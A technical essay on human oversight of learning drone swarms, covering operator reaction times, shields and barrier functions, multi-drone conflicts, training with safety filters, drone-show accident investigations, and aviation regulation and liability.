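The video and command delays come from *AirSwarm* (2025), which measured them on a small drone hovering 10 metres from its Wi-Fi station. The human delay comes from a driving study, *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024), in which drivers took 2.63 seconds on average to notice an accident ahead and pull a trigger that gave them control. A drone operator would probably need longer, because the drivers knew what to expect and had only one vehicle to watch.

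The manoeuvre also takes time, which driving research usually counts separately. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, counts only the time up to the person's first conscious input. A drone that can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared moves 7 centimetres in the remaining 0.17 seconds, and needs about 0.9 seconds to move 2 metres. The operator therefore needs about 3.7 seconds in total, and would have to see the danger when the drones were still 75 metres apart.

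A faster link would not solve this, because even with no link delay the operator would have 0.37 seconds left for the manoeuvre, less than half the time it needs. Network delays are also fairly short already. *Evaluating 5G Networks for U-Space Applications* (2024) measured a round trip of 54 milliseconds at ground level in a dense city and nearly 60 higher up. In ground tests, *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs* (2026) found round trips of about 5 milliseconds over a radio mesh, 30 over private 5G and 150 to 200 by satellite. These figures exclude the time needed to encode and display video, which the field trial in *ReDrone5G* (2026) included.

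Gaps in the link are a bigger problem. In test flights at a German model airfield, *6G NeXt* (2026) found that the connection usually got worse with distance and airspeed, but it also got worse in some places for no apparent reason. The researchers warn that such a spot could be critical if the ground station had to command an avoidance manoeuvre there.

The operator can still correct dangers that develop slowly. The distances and speeds below are invented.

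| Danger | Time until collision | Can the operator correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone comes round a corner 30 m away, closing at 20 m/s | 1.5 s | No |
| A gust pushes a drone at 2 m/s towards a façade 3 m away | 1.5 s | No |
| Two drones 60 m apart close at 20 m/s | 3 s | No |
| A drone flies at 10 m/s towards a crane 100 m away | 10 s | Yes, if already watching that drone |
| A route enters a closed street 500 m ahead, at 10 m/s | 50 s | Yes, with a command to the group |
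| A drone hovers in front of scaffolding | None until the battery runs low | Yes |

An operator who first spends five seconds finding the right drone would need almost nine seconds, which is barely enough for the crane.

Early warnings help with dangers that a system can predict. According to *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), drivers braked faster when an alert came 20 seconds before the request to take control. In another driving study, people preferred an explanation 30 seconds before the critical situation and the request 15 seconds before it. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 300 metres in 30 seconds. A system can realistically give that much notice of a closed street, but not of a drone behind the next building.

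### Shields and barrier functions

An onboard safeguard that reacts in 0.1 seconds would leave 2.9 seconds in the head-on case and 1.4 seconds in the corner case, both more than the manoeuvre needs. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) calls this kind of safeguard run-time assurance.

A shield checks each action the policy chooses and replaces any that a rule forbids. Krasowski and colleagues describe one version in which the policy ranks several actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. Suppose a drone is flying at 10 metres per second towards a wall 10.5 metres away. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. The policy ranks "straight on" first, "slightly left" second and "brake" third. Flying straight on for another tenth of a second would leave only 9.5 metres, so the shield rejects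 that action. It also rejects the slight turn, because the drone would still hit the wall, and executes the braking command.

The shield must act while a safe action still exists. A rule that checked only for a collision in the next step would let the drone fly on until it could no longer stop in time.

A control barrier function makes a similar check for continuous commands. The engineer defines a safety margin h, which is positive when the drone is safe and negative when it is too close to something. The safeguard then accepts only commands that satisfy

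dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

where dh/dt is how fast the margin is changing and α is a positive constant. The margin may therefore shrink, but only slowly when little of it is left.

Say a drone must stay at least 2 metres from a wall, and d is its distance from the wall. The margin is h = d − 2. If the drone flies towards the wall at speed v, the margin shrinks at the same speed, so dh/dt = −v, and the condition becomes

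v ≤ α(d − 2)

With α at 0.5 per second, the drone may fly at up to 10 metres per second when it is 22 metres away, 5 at 12 metres and 1 at 4 metres. At 2 metres, the permitted speed is zero. If the policy proposes 10 metres per second at a distance of 12 metres, the safeguard reduces the speed to 5 metres per second, the closest permitted value.

The choice of α depends on how hard the drone can brake. A drone that follows the speed limit exactly has to slow down at a rate of αv. At 10 metres per second with α at 0.5, that is 5 metres per second squared, the most this drone can manage. With α at 1, the drone could keep its full speed until it was 12 metres away, but it would then have to brake at 10 metres per second squared, twice its limit.

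A version for drones controlled by acceleration commands applies the condition twice, once to the margin and once to how fast the margin changes. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, point out that a vehicle already coasting towards an obstacle may have no acceleration that satisfies the condition. Their safeguard then allows the smallest violation it can find, so safety is no longer fully guaranteed.

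Shields and barrier functions also require the location of the danger. If the drone's sensors miss a crane's boom, the safeguard cannot calculate a margin around it and lets the drone fly on.

### Detect-and-avoid and switching monitors

Detect-and-avoid systems use their own sensors or other aircraft's position reports to track nearby traffic. They project the flight paths forward and check whether the aircraft will come too close. Some then advise a remote pilot, who decides what to do. In the head-on case, the system would have to fly the manoeuvre itself, for example by making one drone climb and the other descend.

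Aircraft that avoid a collision may still fail to get past each other. Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024), in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, simulated encounters between aircraft whose remote pilots followed advice from these systems. In some encounters, the aircraft kept turning away and back again without passing, depending on the angle at which they met and the assumptions about the pilots. The researchers suggest that detect-and-avoid systems should also guide aircraft back to their routes without creating new conflicts.

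A switching monitor, like the one in Mehmood and colleagues' formation robots, replaces the whole controller instead of adjusting one command. It checks one step ahead and hands control to a simpler, trusted controller while that controller can still keep the drone safe.

For a drone over a street, the trusted controller might brake and hover. At 10 metres per second, the drone needs 10 metres to stop, plus 1 metre for the distance it travels during the next 0.1-second step and 2 metres of clearance. The monitor would switch to the trusted controller about 13 metres from the wall, whereas the barrier function above starts slowing the drone at 22 metres. The monitor leaves the policy in control for longer but then stops the flight more abruptly, and the switch may disrupt the policy's memory, as an operator's override does. Hovering is safe only if the drone can measure its position and hold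 it in the wind.

### When avoiding one neighbour endangers another

In a swarm, one safeguard rule may forbid the only actions that another allows. Suppose drone A is in a narrow street between B, 5 metres ahead, and C, 4 metres behind. B and C are flying towards A at 5 and 4 metres per second respectively. All three must stay at least 2 metres apart, and α is 1.

The margin to B is 3 metres, so A and B may approach each other at no more than 3 metres per second. To stay within that limit, A would have to fly backwards at 2 metres per second or faster. The margin to C is 2 metres, so A would have to fly forwards at 2 metres per second or faster. No speed along the street satisfies both conditions, so a safeguard that controls only that speed has no solution. A could escape by climbing, or B and C could slow down.

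*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) shows the same problem with three simulated air taxis. Any two of them could have avoided each other from their starting state, but the three together came closer than the required distance despite trying to avoid it. Conventional collision-avoidance systems for aircraft largely avoid this problem because they are designed for airspace where air traffic control has already kept any third aircraft away.

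Their remedy has three layers. The policy learns to avoid having several neighbours close by, through a penalty that applies only when more than one other aircraft is within a set range. If neighbours come close anyway, the system selects the one with the smallest safety margin. A barrier function then changes the actions of the drone and that neighbour as little as possible.

To keep the safeguard from making the policy too cautious, the researchers left it off for the first half of training. They also increased the required distance gradually from zero.

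The policy was trained with four simulated drones and tested with eight that had to swap places between two lines. All eight reached their goals in every test, and no pair came closer than the required distance. Drones were too close in 9.1% of the recorded data with a learned barrier function and in 8.8% with a conventional one.

The results for air taxis were less clear.

| Simulated air taxis | How the policy was trained | Mean travel time | Share of data with aircraft too close |
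|---|---|---|---|
| 8 merging into one route | Without a safeguard | 676 s | 0.055% |
| | With a safeguard | 618 s | 0.042% |
| | With a safeguard and the penalty | 451 s | 0.021% |
| 16 on two crossing routes | Without a safeguard | 987 s | 0.058% |
| | With a safeguard | 781 s | 0.129% |
| | With a safeguard and the penalty | 661 s | 0.056% |

On the crossing routes, the full method cut travel time by a third but was hardly safer than training without a safeguard. These results come from 25 runs of each method. "Too close" means within the required separation of 1,500 feet, so it does not imply a crash. Three real Crazyflies finished a course with two shared waypoints in 13 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for a policy trained without the safeguard. Choi, Aloor and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only pairs of drones and that the drones avoid each other in only two dimensions.

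A central safeguard can consider all the drones together, but the computation grows quickly because the number of pairs rises from 3 with three drones to 190 with twenty. In experiments by Gadipudi and colleagues, the calculation took 0.3 milliseconds for three drones and 16.9 milliseconds for twenty, which is a third of the time between commands. These times exclude collecting every drone's position by radio.

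Another approach is to give each drone its own block of air. In a system simulated by Sun and colleagues, a data centre assigned each drone a box that should not overlap any other, and the drone chose its own path inside it. This could keep A, B and C apart before any of them needed to swerve. However, the researchers assumed that the data centre could always collect positions and send out new boxes, and a weak spot in the radio link would prevent this.

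Onboard correction can also help in cities, though it doesn't solve the general problem. *Action Correction-Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Path Planning in Urban Environments* (Pan, Han and colleagues, 2026) added a separate correction module to a multi-drone learner. Compared with MADDPG, a standard learning method for groups, the system had a 9% lower probability of hitting obstacles and a 10% higher mission success rate. It also assigned destinations in a new way, which may explain part of the gain.

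### Learning while a safeguard changes the actions

A safeguard raises the same learning question as an operator's correction, because the drone again executes a different action from the one the policy proposed. Suppose the policy proposes 10 metres per second near a wall and the safeguard reduces this to 5. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on the executed action. Otherwise, the critic would learn that flying at 10 metres per second leads to a gentle approach, when the drone actually flew at 5.

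Training on the proposed action can still make sense if the safeguard will always be there. Proposing 10 metres per second then leads to flying at 5, so the critic's estimate is correct for the drone and safeguard together. But Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, identify a problem that arises when the safeguard turns different proposals into the same action. If proposals of 6, 8 and 10 metres per second all lead to flying at 5, they all earn the same reward. The critic's estimates are then the same for all three, and the actor has no gradient to follow back towards 5.

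A penalty for the size of the correction restores the slope:

penalty = w × (proposed action − executed action)²

With w at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 points for proposing 6 metres per second, 0.9 for 8 and 2.5 for 10. The actor can therefore improve its reward by proposing lower speeds. This form of override penalty applies whether or not an operator is watching.

In quadrotor simulations by Krasowski and colleagues, training on the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest corrections. These results are averaged over five learning algorithms, with ten training runs each, which may hide differences between on-policy and off-policy learners. Training on the executed action helped when the safeguard made the smallest possible change, but reduced performance when it substituted a random safe action.

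A penalty can also reduce performance if the best route passes close to danger. Markgraf and colleagues tested this in a task where a simulated vehicle had to take the shortest path around obstacles. The penalty made A2C perform slightly worse on that task, although it clearly helped A2C balance a pendulum and stabilise a quadrotor. Deliveries between tall buildings are probably more like the obstacle task.

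The weight of the penalty also affects how well the policy flies without the safeguard. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated quadrotor to fly a figure of eight, with a maximum score of 250. Their safeguard planned 0.4 seconds ahead and accepted an action only if it could find a safe way to continue.

| Weight of the penalty | Score with the safeguard | Score after removing it |
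|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a weight of 1, the policy flew best while the safeguard was active, but it had come to depend on the corrections. With a weight of 10, removing the safeguard did not lower the average score, but the drone still broke some safety limits. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise keeping the safeguard after training.

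The benefit during training was much larger. Without safeguards or penalties, the quadrotor broke a limit on 83% of training steps, compared with 0.22% when training included the safeguard, the penalty and safe starting positions. In tests on a real Crazyflie, policies trained this way in simulation scored up to 316 out of 375. Policies trained without a safeguard scored 264, or 312 if training included the penalty for breaking limits.

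Gadipudi and colleagues tried to train policies that no longer need the safeguard. After the researchers removed the safeguard, a standard SAC learner collided in 98% of simulated runs with three robots and four obstacles. The safeguard had prevented every collision in training, so the critic had no collisions to learn from, much as an operator's rescue keeps the critic from learning about the boom.

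The method has two parts. First, the learner uses only executed actions and never uses the critic to rate an action missing from the data. Second, the actor learns to imitate the safeguard in thousands of invented near-collision situations, so the robots never have to experience them. With executed actions alone, the robots collided in 8% of runs. With both parts, and with each robot sensing only its surroundings, the robots had no collisions in 1,800 runs across six settings.

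Even so, the true collision rate could be as high as about 1 in 600 runs, which would be far too many for a delivery service. When policies trained with three robots were used to fly sixteen through the same kind of crossing, 7% of runs had a collision. In 17 of 18 real flights with up to five Crazyflies, every drone reached its goal without contact. Motion-capture cameras supplied the drones' positions in these flights. The method is therefore a good way to reduce dependence on a central safeguard, but it does not justify removing onboard protection from drones over a city.

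A policy can also make good use of a safeguard. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), policies learned how long to wait between commands in tasks that included a simulated quadrotor. Without the safeguard, they needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps per run.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores both the proposed action and the executed action. It uses the proposed action, with a penalty, to train the policy, and the executed action to train a model of how the machine moves. A swarm's flight log should likewise keep both actions, along with what caused the change from one to the other.

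### Whether the operator or the safeguard has the last word

Suppose the operator steers the third drone left around the crane's boom, straight into the path of the second drone, which is outside the camera's view. What happens next depends on where the safeguard sits in the chain of commands. Let S(a) be the safeguard's version of an action a. As before, pₜ is the policy's proposal, hₜ is the operator's command and Iₜ is 1 during an override. If the safeguard has the last word, the executed action is

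aₜ = S(Iₜ hₜ + (1 − Iₜ) pₜ)

If the operator has the last word, it is

aₜ = Iₜ hₜ + (1 − Iₜ) S(pₜ)

In the first arrangement, the safeguard checks every command, so it would stop or redirect the third drone. In the second arrangement, it checks only the policy's commands, so the drones would collide unless the second drone could get out of the way by itself.

The argument for letting the safeguard override the operator is strongest for collisions between drones. The operator's picture is 0.17 seconds old, and in that time two drones closing at 20 metres per second come 3.4 metres nearer. The method of Choi, Aloor and colleagues also relies on both drones in a pair carrying out the same solution. If the operator cancels one drone's part, the other drone's part may not be enough to prevent a collision. A final onboard check would also limit the damage if an attacker gained control of the link.

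The case for letting the operator override the safeguard is strongest when the safeguard's information or rules are wrong. Suppose the drone's sensors miss the boom, and the only way past is a 3-metre gap between its tip and a façade. The operator aims for the middle of the gap, but the safeguard is set to keep the drone 2 metres from the façade, so it pushes the drone towards the boom. An operator with a failing drone might also choose to land it hard on an empty roof rather than let it fall on a crowd. A safeguard that forbids every collision would block that choice.

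None of the experiments described here compared the two orders, so the choice rests on reasoning. For a city, it would make sense to let the safeguard decide about other drones and allow the operator to suspend the rule for one fixed obstacle. Suspending the rule should take a separate, deliberate action, such as pressing a second button, so that a startled operator can't switch off the protection with the same movement that steers the drone into danger. The suspension should expire after a few seconds.

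The order also affects training. When the safeguard blocks the operator's turn, the record contains three actions: the policy's proposal, the operator's command and the executed action. An actor that imitated the operator's command would learn to turn into its neighbour, while one that imitated the executed action would learn to stop, which is right here but wrong in the gap beside the boom. If the operator and the safeguard disagree, an engineer should review the record before using it for imitation.

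### When the link fails

If the link fails, the operator cannot control the drone, even if operator commands have top priority. The drone must then stop following the last command. At 10 metres per second, a "left" command that continued for 3 seconds would carry the drone 30 metres, possibly into the building across the street. An onboard timer should cancel the override if no new command arrives within a fraction of a second.

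The next step should depend on who was flying. A drone in ordinary flight can continue under its policy with the onboard safeguard active. But the third drone should brake and hover if its safeguard detects enough room, and it should not go back to the policy that was flying it at the boom.

A drone that has lost its link cannot hover indefinitely. *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs* reports that reconnecting took a few seconds over a radio mesh or private 5G, but a few minutes by satellite. Hovering for a few seconds uses little energy, but hovering for a few minutes may use up what the drone needs to get home. The drone therefore needs a time limit on hovering and a landing place chosen in advance.

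The other drones should stop relying on a disconnected drone to cooperate. Choi, Aloor and colleagues describe a version of their safeguard that assumes a neighbour will take the worst possible action. With 1 metre between them, one of their small, slow drones could stay half a metre from another, whatever the other did. Delivery drones would need much more room, which a narrow street may not have.

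## Accidents, legal duties and continued learning over cities

A drone that loses its link can land by itself, but in a city there may be people underneath. Investigators have examined several such failures at drone light shows, where one pilot launches hundreds of small drones near a crowd. These drones follow programmed paths instead of a learned policy, so the pilot's interventions don't change how they fly in later shows. The accidents still show that one fault can bring down many drones at once and that a person may be able to do little about it.

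### A pilot who tried to stop 500 drones

The most detailed account is the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, which describes a show at Docklands, close to the centre of Melbourne, on 14 July 2023. The drones had no sensors for avoiding each other and relied on accurate positions and timing to stay about 1.5 metres apart.

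| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot starts the launch countdown |
| About 18:30:40 | The control station shows errors for 45 drones that are out of position |
| 18:31:11 | The swarm starts moving towards the show area, with at least 78 more drones out of position |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders the swarm to hold position but has not selected any drones |
| 18:31:48 | A second order reaches every drone still connected |
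| 18:31:55 | The pilot notices a drone flying away, and the copilot then cuts its motors |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The control station loses contact with almost 400 drones |

Of the 500 drones, 427 fell into the harbour because the wind exceeded twice their limit of 8 metres per second as they climbed. The control station displayed the wind speed in a corner of the screen, but it gave no alert, and the pilot did not know the display existed. The pilot told investigators that they would probably have ended the show if they had noticed the reading.

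The override came about a minute after the first errors. Forgetting to select the drones delayed it by only five seconds. The order to hold position then failed because the motors could not produce enough lift in that wind. The drones sank towards the water while the control station still listed most of them as holding position. The screen showed which command each drone had received but not whether the drone could carry it out, and an operator who tells a learning drone to hover in front of a crane needs to know both.

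The pilot had few better choices by then. Ordering the whole swarm home would probably have caused collisions, since the drones could not avoid each other on the way. Instead, the pilot tried to recall the drones with autopilot failures one at a time. Up to ten drones had failed at once, and the pilot had never seen more than one fail at a time. A strong wind affects every drone at once, so their failures happen close together.

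A learned policy might handle moderate gusts better, but it cannot get more lift out of a motor than the motor can produce. It could also add a new weakness, because if every drone carries the same network and the training never included a certain kind of gust, they may all react badly to it at once.

### Orlando and the decision not to intervene

According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, 500 drones, each weighing about a kilogram, were due to perform over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024. Technicians removed two because of faults. The others did not rise in even layers after take-off, and some collided as they moved into their first picture. One drone hit a child in the face and chest. The seven-year-old boy needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

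WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) summarises the final findings. Someone had entered the show's centre about 5 metres out of place and its heading about 7 degrees off. Together, these errors moved the flight area about 18 metres closer to the spectators. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. The pilot's laptop also had an outdated setting for the geofence, the virtual boundary around the flight area, which further reduced the safety margin. The company had no formal process for a second person to check any of this before launch.

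The pilot could see the drones and their telemetry but did not override them after the collisions. Pausing the show took several steps, and the pilot would then have had to recover hundreds of drones partway along their paths. The pilot judged it safest for the audience to let the show continue, and the remaining drones finished it and landed without further incident. Nobody knows what a pause would have done, so this outcome doesn't prove that the decision was right. The case shows that stopping a swarm carries its own risk, and an operator who has not practised a group command may reasonably hesitate to use it.

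The errors at Orlando resemble those that could occur when a company sends out a retrained policy. One wrong number misplaced the entire fleet, and an incomplete update left two drones with different data from the rest. A swarm that shares a policy would need two checks that were missing at Orlando. A second person should approve the new version, and the system should block the launch unless every drone reports that it has loaded that version.

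### Safeguards that worked and still dropped drones

On 25 May 2026, 89 of about 1,000 drones came down during a show at Sydney's Vivid festival. Six landed on boardwalks and a bridge, Cove reported in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*. Nobody was hurt, but a harbour worker 20 metres away heard drones smash onto a concrete marina, according to the British broadcaster LBC.

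Skymagic, which flew the show, blamed an unexpected change in the radio environment. It said the drones lost positional accuracy, which triggered automatic landings, according to City Hub's *Fireworks Replace Drone Displays as Vivid Sydney Cancels Entire Drone Program*. The ATSB has classed the accident partly as a datalink occurrence and expected to finish its investigation in the last quarter of 2026. The ATSB's summary does not describe what the pilot saw or whether they tried an override, so the case is evidence about safeguards but not about human control.

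If Skymagic's account is correct, the safeguard worked as intended, since a drone that cannot determine its position should not keep flying close to others. But the safety of landing straight down depends on what is below, which at Cockle Bay was mostly water. Over the business district, the same response would land drones on pavements and in traffic. Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts argue in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) that an autonomous aircraft must find a landing place it can still reach and compare the risks to people there. They point out that regulators and the industry pay much more attention to preventing failures than to what happens afterwards.

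Cutting the motors has a similar weakness. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigated a swarm of 540 drones in which one climbed out of formation to 196 metres. Vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted the drone's estimate of its height, so it applied thrust to correct a descent that was not happening. Its motors cut out automatically outside the geofence, and it fell into a hedge 50 metres beyond the area the company flying the swarm had kept clear of people. Aviation Safety Network's *Incident UAS Uvify IFO multirotor Unregistered, Saturday 29 March 2025* records that the company decided to enlarge the cleared area until it had fixed the fault.

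The size of that area depends on conditions that may change during the flight. At Docklands, the pilot's settings left 47 to 54 metres between the geofence and a public jetty, although the company's table required 70 metres for a show at 400 feet. The ATSB calculated that a wind of twice the drones' limit would have required more than 100 metres at the planned height. A show can get that much space by closing a harbour for 15 minutes, but a delivery company can't clear 100 metres on both sides of every street, so its drones must rely much more on choosing where to come down.

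### The law on one person and many drones

Part 107, the ordinary American rules for small commercial drones, allows a person to fly only one drone at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. Most commercial flights beyond the operator's sight also need an individual waiver, according to *Beyond Line of Sight* by CSIS, a research institute in Washington. The Orlando company had a waiver for its show. A company that wanted one person to supervise a delivery swarm across a city would need permission to fly several drones at once and to fly them beyond the operator's sight.

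Part 108, a new set of rules, would allow routine flights beyond the operator's sight. The FAA published its proposal in August 2025, almost a year after Congress's deadline. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reported that on 10 July 2026 the agency sent the final version to the White House office that reviews regulations. Its contents were not public then. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline. The details of Part 108 given here therefore come from the 2025 proposal, and the final text may differ.

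The proposal covers package delivery and limits flights to 400 feet above the ground, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. It assumes that the drones largely fly themselves under the supervision of staff called flight coordinators, and it would allow one coordinator to supervise several drones. Under the simpler of its two forms of approval, a delivery company could have up to 100 drones in use. This limit applies to the company's whole fleet and does not set how many drones one person can safely supervise.

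Under the proposal, people would also give the drones simple commands rather than steer them by hand. If the final rule keeps this approach, the five-second left turn around the crane may have to become an order such as "hold", "land" or "take another route". Such an order is easier to give correctly under pressure, but it gives the policy less to learn from. The network would receive one decision instead of 100 steering commands, and onboard software would choose the path around the boom.

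The proposed right-of-way rules would sometimes require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones, but Ryan notes that this would not apply over areas in the highest category of population density. A swarm above a business district would therefore have to avoid even a helicopter that was not broadcasting its position. The operator may not see the helicopter in time either, since each drone's video covers only part of the sky.

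Australian law similarly bars anyone from flying more than one drone at a time without approval from the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA). The approval for the Docklands company named individual pilots and allowed only one manufacturer's drones, weighing up to 750 grams. It also required the drones to respond safely and automatically if they lost their data link. To qualify, the pilot had trained with progressively more drones, from one up to 1,050, and passed a CASA check. These conditions suit a scripted show because the paths are known in advance. An approval for a learning swarm would also have to cover how the drones choose their paths.

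The European Union regulates drone traffic through U-space, airspace in which drones must use shared digital services. Implementing Regulation 2021/664, which has applied since January 2023, makes four services compulsory. Drones must transmit their identity and position, and their operators must receive information about restricted zones and about nearby traffic. Each flight also needs an authorisation, which a service provider grants after checking the plan against other flights. The authorisation limits how far a drone may stray from its plan. A detour around the crane could exceed that limit, so the company should request enough room for overrides when it plans the flight.

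Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the designers of high-risk AI systems to make sure that people can understand, override and stop them. However, Article 2 exempts products from most of the Act if they fall under certain existing safety laws, including EU aviation law as it applies to drones and their remote controls. Article 14 therefore does not directly bind drone makers. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, into account when it writes new aviation rules. How much control an operator must have over a learning swarm will depend on those rules.

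### Whether the approved policy is still flying

A regulator approves a particular system. If an operator's correction, such as a left turn, changes the learned policy, the next drone to take off may no longer match the system the regulator examined. A company has three ways to deal with this.

| Approach | Effect of the left turn | What a regulator can examine | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
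| Keep the policy fixed | Saves one flight | One version | The next drone may repeat the mistake |
| Retrain on the ground and test again | May improve the next version | Each version before release | Delay, and possible new mistakes elsewhere |
| Update the policy in flight | Changes later flights at once | The learning process and its limits | No version lasts long enough for thorough testing |

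Regulators have mostly written guidance for fixed control policies. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers systems that learn before approval and then stay frozen. It excludes systems that keep learning in service and leaves reinforcement learning for later work. Its two levels cover AI that assists people or works with them. A swarm that makes its own flight decisions while a person stands ready to override it would probably belong to a third level, which the guidance does not cover. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on detailed requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation, based on the same step-by-step approach.

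The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) similarly treats "learned" AI, which stays the same in service, and "learning" AI, which continues to change, as different problems. Engineers can test a learned system much as they test other software, but a learning system would also need some assurance about versions that do not exist yet. Neither document bans learning in flight, but neither gives companies a practical way to get it approved.

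If a policy completes n test flights without a crash, its highest plausible crash rate is about 3/n, by a standard rule of thumb. Showing that a policy crashes on fewer than one flight in 100,000 would take about 300,000 flights without a crash. Suppose a delivery fleet makes 1,000 flights a day and updates its policy every evening. Each version then makes only 1,000 flights, which, even without a crash, can show only that it crashes on fewer than about one flight in 333. Updating after each override would leave even less evidence about each version. Simulation can supply many more flights, but they include only the hazards that somebody has put in the simulator.

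Even after a small correction, some of the old evidence may no longer apply, because training a network on one situation also affects its behaviour in others. Only testing can show how the left turn at the crane has changed the flying beside scaffolding or at a junction. An engineer could limit the size of each update, but a small change in a steering command may still matter when the drone is flying close to a wall.

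Updating policies in flight can also leave the drones in a swarm with different policies. If each drone learned separately from its own overrides, the four delivery drones would soon have four different policies, none of which had trained alongside the others. If they shared every update by radio, a drone with poor reception could miss one. The partial update at Orlando happened on the ground, where the crew had time to check every drone. In the air, the drones might have to avoid each other while a new version was still arriving.

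Retraining on the ground fits existing aviation practice better. The Docklands company's CASA-approved operations manual required a test flight after every update to the drones' built-in software and a record of it in the maintenance log. A company could treat a retrained policy the same way. The tests should include the crane that prompted the correction, ordinary streets where the drones' behaviour should not change, and every hazard the policy once handled badly. The company could then try the new version on a few routes before installing it across the fleet.

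The operator also has to learn about the new version. At Docklands, the wind display had come with an update to the control software. The pilots had tried the new version before using it, but the company had no process for making sure that each of them knew every relevant feature. The ATSB recommended that it create one. A retrained policy would be harder to learn, because its changes do not appear on a screen. If the old policy always stopped in front of scaffolding and the new one flies around it, an operator who expects a stop may override a good manoeuvre.

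A fleet with a fixed policy can still respond to the crane before the next release. Within minutes of the first override, the company could mark the boom on its drones' shared map and close the airspace around it. This works even if the drones' sensors miss the boom, as long as their routes or safeguards use the map. The company can store the correction for later training. For flights over people, updating the map quickly and changing the network only after tests makes more sense than learning in flight.

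### Responsibility for a bad correction

Suppose the operator turns the third drone left around the crane, although flying over the roof on the right would have been safer. The drone passes over a crowded bus stop for two seconds without incident. An engineer adds the recording to the training data, and the next version of the policy turns left in similar streets. A month later, another of the company's drones loses a motor above a different bus stop and injures someone.

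The operator contributed to this accident but should not be held responsible for all of it. The operator had only a few seconds to prevent a collision, and did prevent it. The engineer had days to examine the recording, and the company decided how to test the new version and when to release it. A single poor turn by an operator puts people at risk once, but if 100 drones learn that turn and each meets a similar obstacle once a day, it puts people at risk 100 times a day. The duty to check a correction should therefore grow when it goes from one person's emergency action to part of every drone's policy.

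Accident reports suggest how investigators would divide the causes, though they do not decide legal liability. At Orlando, the NTSB named the pilot's failure to position the show correctly as the probable cause, even though the company had no independent check that might have caught the mistake. At Docklands, the ATSB gave more weight to the conditions around the pilot, who had taken on a departed manager's duties, dealt with the client in the last minutes before launch, and relied on checklists that did not mention the available wind tests. Investigators who looked only at the person at the controls would miss what made the mistake likely, and the same is true when an operator makes a mistaken correction.

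The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. In deciding whether a product was defective, courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise from software updates under its control. A company that makes a drone and retrains its policy could therefore not avoid liability by arguing that the policy was safe when the drone left the factory. If the delivery company retrains the policy without the manufacturer, responsibility is less clearly divided, and the two companies should settle it in their contract.

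Assigning responsibility requires good records. The Docklands pilot had started a screen recording 50 minutes before the show, which let investigators follow the commands and conversations almost second by second. But a status window covered the map during the critical minute, so the recording did not show where the drones were. A swarm that learns should store the data behind the display. The log of each override should include the actions, the operator's identity, the policy version and what the operator saw. The company should also record which policy versions it trained on each correction, so that it can trace the damage if a correction turns out to be bad.

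Deleting the record of a bad correction does not undo its effect, because the network's weights have already changed and later training may have built on them. The quickest remedy is to return every drone to the last version from before the correction, so the company must keep that version. It can then retrain without the bad record. The drones would temporarily lose any good corrections made since that version, so the operators would need a warning that old mistakes may return.

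### Who may take control and who may teach

A command that overrides the policy can also cause a crash. The AAIB (2025) investigated an accident beside a hospital in Coventry on 25 March 2025, when a drone flying beyond its pilot's sight crashed as it was coming in to land. A second pilot was waiting near the site, ready to take over with a hand controller, but the controller was still set to "disarm". When the drone came within range, a software bug allowed the setting to take effect. The motors lost power, the emergency parachute stopped working, and the drone fell 60 metres into a wood.

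The company had added the second pilot as a protection, but the connection to that pilot brought the drone down without anyone meaning to override anything. A controller that comes into range should have no effect until its settings match what the drone is doing and the person holding it confirms that they want control. Cutting the motors should require a separate confirmation, but it has to remain possible, because at Docklands the copilot cut them to stop a drone that was flying away.

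An attacker who can send override commands could do the same damage on purpose by steering the third drone into the boom. If the swarm learns from corrections, the attacker could also repeatedly steer the drone somewhere that looks harmless, such as low over one particular street, until the policy learns to fly there. The drones would then carry out the attack without further commands, even long after the company had closed the security gap. A reward filter might reject some of these false corrections, but an attacker could choose manoeuvres that reduce the drone's reward only slightly.

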